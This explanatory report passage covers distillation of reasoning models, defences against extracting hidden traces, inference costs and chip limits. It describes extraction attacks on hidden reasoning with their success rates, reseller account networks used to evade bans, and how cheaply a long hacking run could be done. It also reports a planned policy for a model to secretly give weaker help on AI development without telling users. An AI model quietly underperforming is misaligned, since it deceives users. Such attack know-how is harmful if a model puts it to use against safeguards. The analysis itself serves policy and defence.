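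So the meek-models argument works better for any fixed task than for the lead as a whole. A small model can now do what only R1 and a few others could do in 2025, but the leaders have moved on to longer and harder tasks. Interconnects calls this "perpetual catch-up". The leaders' continued advantage does little to help anyone trying to restrict a dangerous ability, because an ability that is dangerous today will be nearly as dangerous when open models reach it, even if the frontier is far ahead.

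### How much of China's progress came from American models?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies say that some of the developers behind them have copied from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it later made a similar accusation about Alibaba. It argued that distillation lets rivals acquire powerful abilities much faster and more cheaply. The US government responded with an executive order and a bill in Congress, a response that Interconnects' *The distillation panic* criticises as hasty.

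SCSP argues more broadly that systematic extraction helps Chinese companies keep up. It cites a report that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. But SCSP concedes that the narrowing of the gap doesn't reveal its cause, because benchmark scores don't distinguish Chinese engineering from copied ability.

Lambert argues in Interconnects that the effect is overstated. He thinks the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are too few to matter much. The exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax might come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens of such data for its Olmo 3 model. But using the data well is a research problem, and output from a given teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse.

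Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) adds that traces mainly help at the start, by giving a model its first reasoning habits or some initial ability in a new field such as research physics. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The teacher model matters less as companies spend more on that stage, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

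*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese companies use American models because it is cheaper than paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, as American companies do. If they lost access to Claude, they could pay experts at home instead. On this view, the hard parts of RLVR are varied training tasks and reliable checks, which a company has to build for itself.

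DeepSeek's results suggest that a large base model needs a teacher much less than a small one does, and the companies Anthropic accused train large models. Distillation easily beat reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, but the much larger R1-Zero learned to reason well without any example traces. R1-Zero's base model may already have picked up reasoning traces from the internet, so DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, before o1 came out. The result scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. So a model can learn to reason without a teacher, though a distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%.

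Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but less than tenfold. The savings can be much larger for one narrow skill, such as competition mathematics. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. With a fourfold reduction, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would in effect have 40% as much.

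Chinese companies can also catch up by developing their own methods, such as DeepSeek's GRPO, and by learning from published research and from people who change jobs. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, although OpenAI had not explained how to build one. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, adds hacking and theft by insiders. She considers the evidence of distillation strong but thinks several other factors matter at least as much.

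Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, while Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both work for organisations that distil other people's models. The direct test would be to train the same large model twice, once with text from American models and once without, and compare the results. Until someone publishes such a test, the most reasonable reading is that distillation has saved Chinese companies time and compute, especially in fields new to them, but they would have built strong reasoning models without it.

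Cutting off the supply would therefore set them back only temporarily, according to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, with the worst effects on independent companies that lack the data of a ByteDance or a Xiaomi. It would not affect the public models that already serve as teachers. Anyone who runs R1 can see its full reasoning, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that the s1 project soon replaced its Google traces with traces from R1. Copying now runs in the other direction too, as Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects.

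## Can developers stop others from copying their models' reasoning?

Developers can make reasoning traces much harder to collect, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported large improvements in the autumn of 2026. But developers can't prevent all copying, because a rival can also learn from a model's final answers, which every paying customer has to receive. The defences also leave honest customers paying for reasoning they can't read.

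### Why companies show summaries

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning traces since o1 and shows users a summary instead. Google and Anthropic do much the same. A summary gives users a rough idea of how the model reached its answer, but it leaves out most of the small steps that make a trace good training material.

In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the trace, but two years later it put more weight on safety. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, shares the Frontier Model Forum's concern about student models that lack the teacher's safety measures. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair it and to people who attack it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) raises the same concern and accuses Z.ai of distilling the hacking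 abilities of leading American models. Commercial and safety reasons both favour secrecy, so it is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour how much each matters.

OpenAI and Anthropic object to distillation only when it is done without permission. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions. Unauthorised copying is hard to detect from a single request, which rarely shows who sent it or what they will do with the answer.

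### How much more a full trace teaches

OpenAI tested whether hiding the reasoning trace makes a difference. It had a teacher model of about Astra's level do programming and defensive cybersecurity work, then trained two student models on the results. According to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), both students started from the same base model. One learned from the exact reasoning traces, and the other from the summaries and final answers a customer would see. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning.

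日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study, gives the students' scores on two cybersecurity tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as the components of web browsers. These are the scores at the largest inference budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
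|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student clearly learned more from the exact traces. The teacher had done only permitted, defensive work, yet its traces also made the student better at exploiting flaws. OpenAI concludes that a large collection of traces can pass on skills beyond the tasks in it, so screening out harmful requests would not be enough.

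But reinforcement learning helped the students more than exact traces did. On both tests, the student given only summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student given exact traces had scored before it. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the summary student's score by 29 points, while the exact-trace student led by 12 points before reinforcement learning and 8 after. This fits Nathan Lambert's view that traces mainly help at the start of training. A company that is good at reinforcement learning would lose time without them but could still make a lot of progress.

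The advantage also depended on the inference budget. After reinforcement learning, with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the other student scored 13.6%. The other student may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens. The experiment used one starting model and one training method, and OpenAI plans to try others.

### The campaigns of 2026

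On 12 February, in the year's first prominent accusation, OpenAI told American lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, with disguised methods that got around OpenAI's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail. It reported 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on skills that agents need, such as coding and using tools, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

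DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but the most varied. DeepSeek had Claude write step-by-step reasoning that could serve as training data. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which gave it a reward signal for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can't check. Finally, it had Claude write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

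Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies got access through resellers. The resellers spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with unrelated requests from ordinary customers.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The announcement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also contains no response from the three companies.

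By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, about nine times the February total for all three companies. The campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic said the methods used across the seven companies included using stolen credit cards, secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude, and buying other people's Claude conversations from resellers.

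On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a different campaign, aimed directly at its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that it began with a little activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it shut the campaign down. OpenAI states in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations. Outside researchers also showed that hidden traces could be recovered, and OpenAI has fixed the flaw it found.

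OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. CyberScoop, the news site that ran the article, asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 16,000 prompts worked. Even if all of them did, they would have produced far fewer traces than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, though many more than the 1,000 Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1. The campaign could therefore have helped teach a model a narrow skill, but two days at that rate could not have supplied enough traces to train a whole reasoning model.

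### Blocking requests and finding linked accounts

OpenAI trains its model to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning but still give ordinary explanations when asked. The training uses attacks that have worked in the past as examples. OpenAI also uses separate models, called classifiers, to check what users send and what the model sends back. Anthropic uses classifiers too, in two stages.

Another defence makes it harder to move hidden reasoning out of the conversation in which the model produced it. When software built on GPT-6.2 continues a conversation, it can carry the earlier reasoning along but can't read it. If the software changes an earlier message, OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that came after that message.

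Checks on single requests can miss a campaign whose requests all look innocent. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, which any customer might send once. The warning sign is tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

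Once OpenAI has linked a group of accounts, it can ban them together. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the company bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. Companies also tell each other about signs of copying, since a network that loses access to one company's models may move to another's. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes such an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

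Identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI tightened its sign-up process after the July campaign. Under rules that took effect on 20 November, businesses also need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models. The same rules forbid customers from using its models to grade answers, write training problems or select data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf.

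### How well the defences work

日本時事新聞 gives the results of OpenAI's own tests, in which six attacking models tried to extract hidden reasoning. The attackers could change tactics in response to what they saw, but had only the information that an outside user would have. These were their average success rates:

| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
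| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is 270-fold, but it overstates how much harder an attacker's job has become, because an attacker can choose the easier target. That used to be an earlier request, with a success rate of 54.0%, and is now the current one, at 0.9%. The improvement against the best available attack is therefore

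54.0 / 0.9 = 60-fold,

which is still very large.

If each success yields one full trace, an attacker now needs about 111 attempts per trace (1 / 0.009), compared with about two before. Collecting 1,000 traces would take around 111,000 attempts, and collecting 800,000 would take 89 million. Anthropic attributed more than 89 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. A low success rate is therefore not enough to stop an attacker that can send requests on this scale, unless the company also notices the failed attempts and bans the accounts behind them.

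The two models differ in more than their defences, so the tests can't show how much each defence contributed. Attackers will also use methods that OpenAI's six models didn't. OpenAI has begun to add some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra.

In October, Anthropic estimated from early evidence that its new methods had made the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract "10 to 100 times lower", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This estimate comes from real use, which makes it more relevant than a laboratory test. But Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the measured amount would also fall if some distillers were still collecting data but had learned to hide it better.

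### What the figures leave out

Anthropic's estimate covers reasoning extracted on its own platform, according to 日本時事新聞. Customers can also reach Claude through other companies' cloud services, and Anthropic found in February that resellers were spreading their traffic across those too. Copiers will tend to move to whichever provider has the weakest protection, so a sharp fall in extraction at one company may partly reflect copiers moving elsewhere.

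Final answers are a larger gap in developers' protection against copying. After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's student model trained on summaries came within ten points of the other student on both cybersecurity tests. A coding agent's programs and the record of commands it ran are useful training material even without the reasoning behind them, and a company can't hide them from the customers who pay for them.

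When DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, it didn't need Claude's reasoning either, only its scores. Anthropic also found distillers generating tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. These grades and tasks help with the later stages of training, where reasoning traces matter less.

Companies can also buy conversations that ordinary users had with a model. Because the users were doing real work, their requests would not show the repetitive patterns that reveal a distillation campaign. The model's owner might be able to stop a reseller from serving new customers, but it can't take back conversations the reseller has already recorded.

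Some copying is too indirect to measure. Interconnects describes a common process in which a developer uses a GPT model to create a first batch of data, trains a small specialised model on it, and uses that model to produce or clean far more data for a final model. The final model may never have trained on any text that GPT wrote. It would be hard to tell how much of its ability came from GPT, or to forbid such use without also forbidding a lot of ordinary data processing.

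### Altering traces so that they teach badly

Instead of hiding the trace, a company could change it so that a person can still read it but a student learns little from it. Researchers call this antidistillation. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe it as a game in which the company moves first by publishing altered traces, and the copier then chooses the student that learns best from them. The company wants to find

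max over D of [min over S of error(S, D)],

where D is the set of altered traces, S is a type of student, and error(S, D) is how badly that student does after training on D. In words, the company looks for alterations that would hurt even the student best able to cope with them.

Earlier methods made this easier by assuming that the company knows roughly what kind of model the student is. One, antidistillation sampling, adjusts the teacher's choice of each token to harm a stand-in student. Its traces often stop making sense. In one example, the word "fiber" keeps appearing in a mathematics problem. Another method retrains the teacher's final layer and produces traces that are very hard for people to follow. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also reports that the leading methods make the teacher significantly worse, and proposes having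 a second model rewrite the traces afterwards.

Obvious alterations also fail for a practical reason, which is that a copier who notices them can remove the bad traces before training. Hartman and colleagues therefore looked at how visible the changes are. Suppose the company adds random noise to the teacher's scores for possible tokens at k places in a trace. They show that

expected divergence ≤ k × σ² / 2,

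where σ² is the amount of noise at each place and divergence measures how far the altered probabilities are from the originals. Changing 50 tokens in a 5,000-token trace gives a limit one hundredth as high as changing all of them with the same noise. It is therefore better to make a few changes where they do the most damage.

Hartman and colleagues chose to alter sentences in which the model plans its next step or reconsiders the last one, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". Research on reasoning traces has found that these sentences influence the final answer far more than routine calculations do. The group's method, TraceGuard, finds them by searching for common words that mark a change of direction, and it requires no information about the student, the model trained on the traces. Students trained on the altered traces did worse than students trained on the originals.

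TraceGuard's choice of target fits the results of s1, which learned well from traces that were often wrong. False numbers in a trace may therefore do little harm to a model trained on it, while damage to the planning and checking could do more. But TraceGuard is a proof of concept, and a developer copying the model could repair some of the damage with reinforcement learning.

A company could also try to prove copying after it has happened by adding a watermark to its model's output. A watermark is a hidden pattern that later shows up in any student model trained on that output. According to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, most such watermarks rely on how often certain tokens appear, and sometimes falsely flag models that weren't trained on the output. A developer accused of copying can then plausibly claim that the result is a false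 alarm.

A more basic problem with altered traces is that honest customers would read them too. The alterations work best when copiers can't detect them, but then customers can't detect them either, and may rely on a damaged explanation to check an answer. Openly withholding reasoning seems better, since customers at least know that something is missing.

Anthropic planned a similar kind of concealment for Claude Fable 5, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The model was to give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. After a public outcry in June, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. That policy didn't involve altered traces, but the reaction suggests that customers would object if they learned a company had been secretly damaging the reasoning it showed them.

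### What users lose

Customers can't tell whether a large bill for hidden reasoning came from a hard problem or from a model repeating itself without making progress. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026), an engineer, worries more about safety, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Someone who sees it in time can stop the agent before it does something destructive, such as deleting files.

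O'Shei accepts that traces aren't always reliable, and studies of RLVR have found that the written reasoning sometimes has little effect on the answer. But a summary has the same weakness and adds others. Hartman and colleagues cite research showing that summaries can add claims that weren't in the trace and leave out important logical steps. A customer therefore can't tell from a sensible summary whether the reasoning behind it was sensible.

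Developers also lose some freedom in how they build their software. Many harnesses shorten old messages or tool results to save tokens. With GPT-6.2, such an edit makes the system discard the reasoning that came after the edited text. The model then has to work things out again, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends either adding to a conversation without changing earlier parts or using its own compaction feature, which keeps the later reasoning. The loss could be substantial in long tasks. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when the harness preserved its reasoning and used compaction.

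Developers can also block legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic puts its rate below 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 10,000 a day for a service that handles ten million. It acknowledges that it charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to change their software. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's report gives no rate for mistaken blocks.

The companies respond that full traces are too dangerous to give to everyone. OpenAI points to its experiment in which traces of harmless work made a student model better at hacking. It offers summaries instead. Anthropic says it wants safeguards that don't make its models worse for legitimate customers. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, and that their efforts against misuse have had "mixed success".

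This answer is a fair reason not to publish every trace, but it doesn't give customers another way to check an agent's reasoning. They have to trust the developer to watch for trouble, and the developer may not know what a particular customer's agent is supposed to do. Developers could compromise by giving full traces to customers who pass strict identity checks and accept limits on their use, as Anthropic does with some of its less restricted models. The checks would have to be better than those of early 2026, when people set up fraudulent accounts through programmes meant for researchers and start-ups.

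Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested to journalists on 23 July that developers can solve the problem with technology. This was the day before the surge of requests for OpenAI's hidden reasoning. The later defences support his view for reasoning traces, but they protect answers much less. The only complete defence for answers is not to sell the model, or to sell it to very few people.

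## Does the cost of running reasoning models limit who can use their full ability?

Someone who obtains a strong model's weights, by downloading or stealing them, still has to pay to run it. That cost limits how many people can use a reasoning model at its best, but it does little to stop one determined user with a single important task. At current prices, 100 million tokens from one of the best models cost about $4,000, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly.

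### Ord's argument

In his February 2025 Forethought paper, Toby Ord compared improvements from training with improvements from inference. A developer pays for training once, and anyone who gets the weights benefits, but whoever runs the model has to pay for inference on every task.

Ord considered a scenario in which training compute stayed at GPT-4's level while inference compute per task rose a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was already falling about fourfold a year. Running the model for as many customers as a leading company serves would cost the thief far more. Open-weight models would become both less useful and less dangerous, because they too would be expensive to run.

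Chips would also limit how many copies could run at once. A developer that has just trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated that they could run "millions" of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, those chips can handle only one hundredth as many tasks, so five million copies become 50,000. A new model would then change the world less at release. Ord added that the first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give researchers and governments some time to study the systems before they spread.

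### When running a model costs more than training it

Ord's formula for the compute that a model uses over its lifetime is

C ≈ N × D + P + d × N × I,

where C is total compute, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, P is the compute for post-training, d is the number of queries the model answers, and I is the number of tokens it generates per query. For a model like GPT-4, Ord's rough values are N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. Pre-training then takes 10²⁵ units of compute and each query takes 10¹⁵. Leaving out post-training, deployment costs more than training once

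d > D / I = 10¹³ / 10³ = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion queries. The number of parameters cancels out, because both training and inference use all of them. The formula also ignores constant factors. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so the true threshold is closer to 30 billion queries. Ord understood that commercial frontier models usually pass it.

Longer reasoning lowers the threshold. At 100,000 tokens per query, deployment overtakes pre-training after only 100 million queries by Ord's rough arithmetic.

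Someone who already has the weights pays only for the last part of the formula, d × N × I. How much the weights save them therefore depends on what they want to do:

| Use | Queries | Tokens per query | Compute to run | Share of total compute saved by having the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large service, short answers | 10¹⁰ | 10³ | 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Large service, long reasoning | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1% |
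| One very hard task | 1 | 10⁸ | 10²⁰ | 99.999% |

So Ord's argument applies well to a company that wants to copy a rival's business, but not to someone who wants to carry out one attack and avoids nearly all of the model's cost by getting the weights.

Under the formula, developers also have a reason to keep training larger models. When deployment makes up most of the cost, using ten times as much inference per query raises the total about tenfold, while using ten times as much training compute raises it only about threefold. Developers usually split extra training compute evenly between parameters and data, so the model has about √10 times as many parameters and each token costs about three times as much. A company with many customers may therefore prefer to train a better model rather than have a weaker one think for longer.

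### The price of one very hard task

Giving a model 100,000 times the compute of an ordinary 1,000-token answer would use 100 million tokens, which would cost $1,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. The best models cost more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company charges $40 per million output tokens, so the task would cost $4,000. It would have cost $5,000 with the previous version, Fable 5.1. With Claude Mythos Preview it would have cost more than $10,000, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at $50 per million output tokens and described this as less than half the Preview's price.

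A budget of 100 million tokens is realistic. AISI allowed that much in its simulated attack on a company network, and some models were still improving when they reached the limit. A real run could cost much less than $4,000, because many of the tokens an agent processes are earlier text that it is rereading, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text its system has stored. If nine tenths of the tokens were stored text, the run would cost about $420.

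The first attempt may fail. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the user can tell when one has worked, the expected cost is ten times that of a single attempt, or $40,000 at the full output price. That is a lot of money for a teenager, but not for a criminal gang or a small intelligence agency.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. At 100 tokens per second, one unbroken trace of 100 million tokens would take more than 11 days. Anthropic sells a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which could shorten this to under five days for $8,000. Splitting the work among parallel attempts is faster still, but only some tasks allow it.

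Running costs probably do reduce the quality of what someone can do on a large scale. A fraudster who wants a million personalised messages of 1,000 tokens each needs a billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at Fable's price. Giving each message 100 times as much reasoning would raise the bill to $4 million, so the fraudster would presumably use a cheaper model and accept worse messages.

That October, Ord (2025) revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. The new version predicts only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the importance of open weights and of protecting closed ones. It also acknowledges that some misuse could become easier, because someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can get it from more models by running them for longer. Ord's example is finding information needed to get chemical or biological weapons. Hacking seems a better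 example, since an agent can try an attack and learn from its failure. By contrast, AISI's results on medical questions suggest that a model without tools gains little from thinking longer about facts it doesn't know.

Fable 5.2 is a poor choice for such misuse because Anthropic screens requests and sends many of those about hacking or biology to weaker models. Someone planning an attack has more reason to run an open-weight model on rented chips, paying only for the hardware.

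### Falling prices

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold per year. In a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that this cost is falling six times as fast as that of computing power and four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing.

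In their main example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is a roughly 725-fold fall, compared with about 40-fold over the same period at the average rate.

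*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate, finding that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Including the number of tokens matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but use many tokens. Better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall per year, and the rest came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Costs fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year for scores in the highest range, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

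Some of the savings come from shorter reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

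If the price of a $4,000 task fell fivefold a year, the task would cost $160 after two years, and at 13-fold a year it would cost about $24. At either rate, a law or company policy that relied on high running costs to prevent misuse would soon stop working. Leicht predicted this problem in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, soon after OpenAI announced o3. Leicht expected high inference costs to make misuse harder for a while, and worried that lawmakers would respond by exempting open-weight models from rules meant to last for years.

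These rates may not apply to dangerous tasks. The estimates don't measure hacking, and they cover biology only through exam questions such as those in GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also warns that small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle on other tasks. It suspects that a model below some minimum size can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it.

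Meanwhile, the best performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because models grew larger and reasoned for longer. Du (2026) found a similar split in token prices. Overall, prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but prices for developers' flagship models showed almost no trend, which Du attributes to the higher price of reasoning models. New abilities are therefore expensive at first but soon become cheap.

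Tabarrok thinks falling prices make open models less of a threat, since frontier companies can also offer older levels of performance more and more cheaply. That may be true commercially, but a person those companies refuse to serve can't use their cheaper models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that open-weight models already provided most of the best value at low and medium prices in November 2025.

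### Chips as a limit on use

American export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips, which limits the compute Chinese companies have for inference as well as training. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, is one example of the effect.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units at the site and estimate how much power its computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it had probably installed. They estimated that Horinger has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to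 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

A rough calculation shows what Horinger could do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose it achieves a tenth of that while running a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Each chip then produces

10¹⁴ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 500 tokens per second,

and the whole site produces about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. That is enough for 3.5 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. With 100 times as much reasoning per answer, the site could give only 35 million answers a day, far too few for a country of 1.4 billion people.

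But Horinger could run 35,000 tasks of 100 million tokens each in a day. A government could search a lot of foreign software for flaws using only a small part of the site. A single server with eight H100s could finish one 100-million-token task in about seven hours if the work could run in parallel. Limits on a country's total chip supply can restrict mass use of reasoning models, but no plausible export control would keep a determined group from getting one server.

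China's total supply of computing power will probably stay far below America's for some years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a 25th as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to hold a model's weights and its record of the text so far. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping export controls. It calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

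Chinese companies also use foreign chips without importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that in 2026 they had remote access to foreign data centres with the equivalent of one million H100s, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and that this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that people have also smuggled about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how the American government and AI companies acted together in November against smuggling, remote access and distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result.

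Ord argues in his revised paper that inference scaling makes export controls, checks on cloud customers and monitoring of data centres less effective. Training a frontier model works best with a huge number of chips in one place, which is hard to hide, while many smaller sites can share the work of inference. Leicht argues that countries with few chips could once have relied on free models from abroad, but a free reasoning model is of limited use to a country that can't run it at scale, and nobody can stockpile inference compute for an emergency. Both arguments are sound. Governments will find it harder to see who is running a model, and the number of chips in a country will matter more for how widely its people can use one.

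### Paying for more reasoning

Ord points out that before reasoning models, almost no one could get better AI assistance than a subscription of about $20 a month provided. By early 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute. Du calculates that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as models without reasoning. Anthropic now offers Fable 5.2 on five plans, all of them paid.

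Falling prices turn much of this inequality into a delay. If a task costs more than someone can pay, the time they have to wait is

years = log(price / budget) / log(yearly fall in price).

A person with $40 to spend would have to wait about 1.8 years to afford a $4,000 task if prices fell 13-fold a year, or about 2.9 years if they fell fivefold a year.

The delay matters more when a person is competing with someone who can pay to avoid it. A student who wants help with calculus loses little by using a model that was the best available two years ago. A tenant in a legal dispute could lose a lot if the landlord's lawyers can buy a hundred times as much reasoning about the same documents. Later improvements to the tenant's model may not remove that disadvantage, because the landlord's model will improve too.

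Computer security has a similar problem. Suppose a hospital relies on 500 programs and wants a model to use 100 million tokens looking for flaws in each. At $4,000 per program, the search would cost $2 million, and the hospital would have to repeat it as the software changed, but an attacker could spend $4,000 on just the program that looked weakest. Makers of widely used software can spread the cost across their customers, but small organisations with unusual systems can't.

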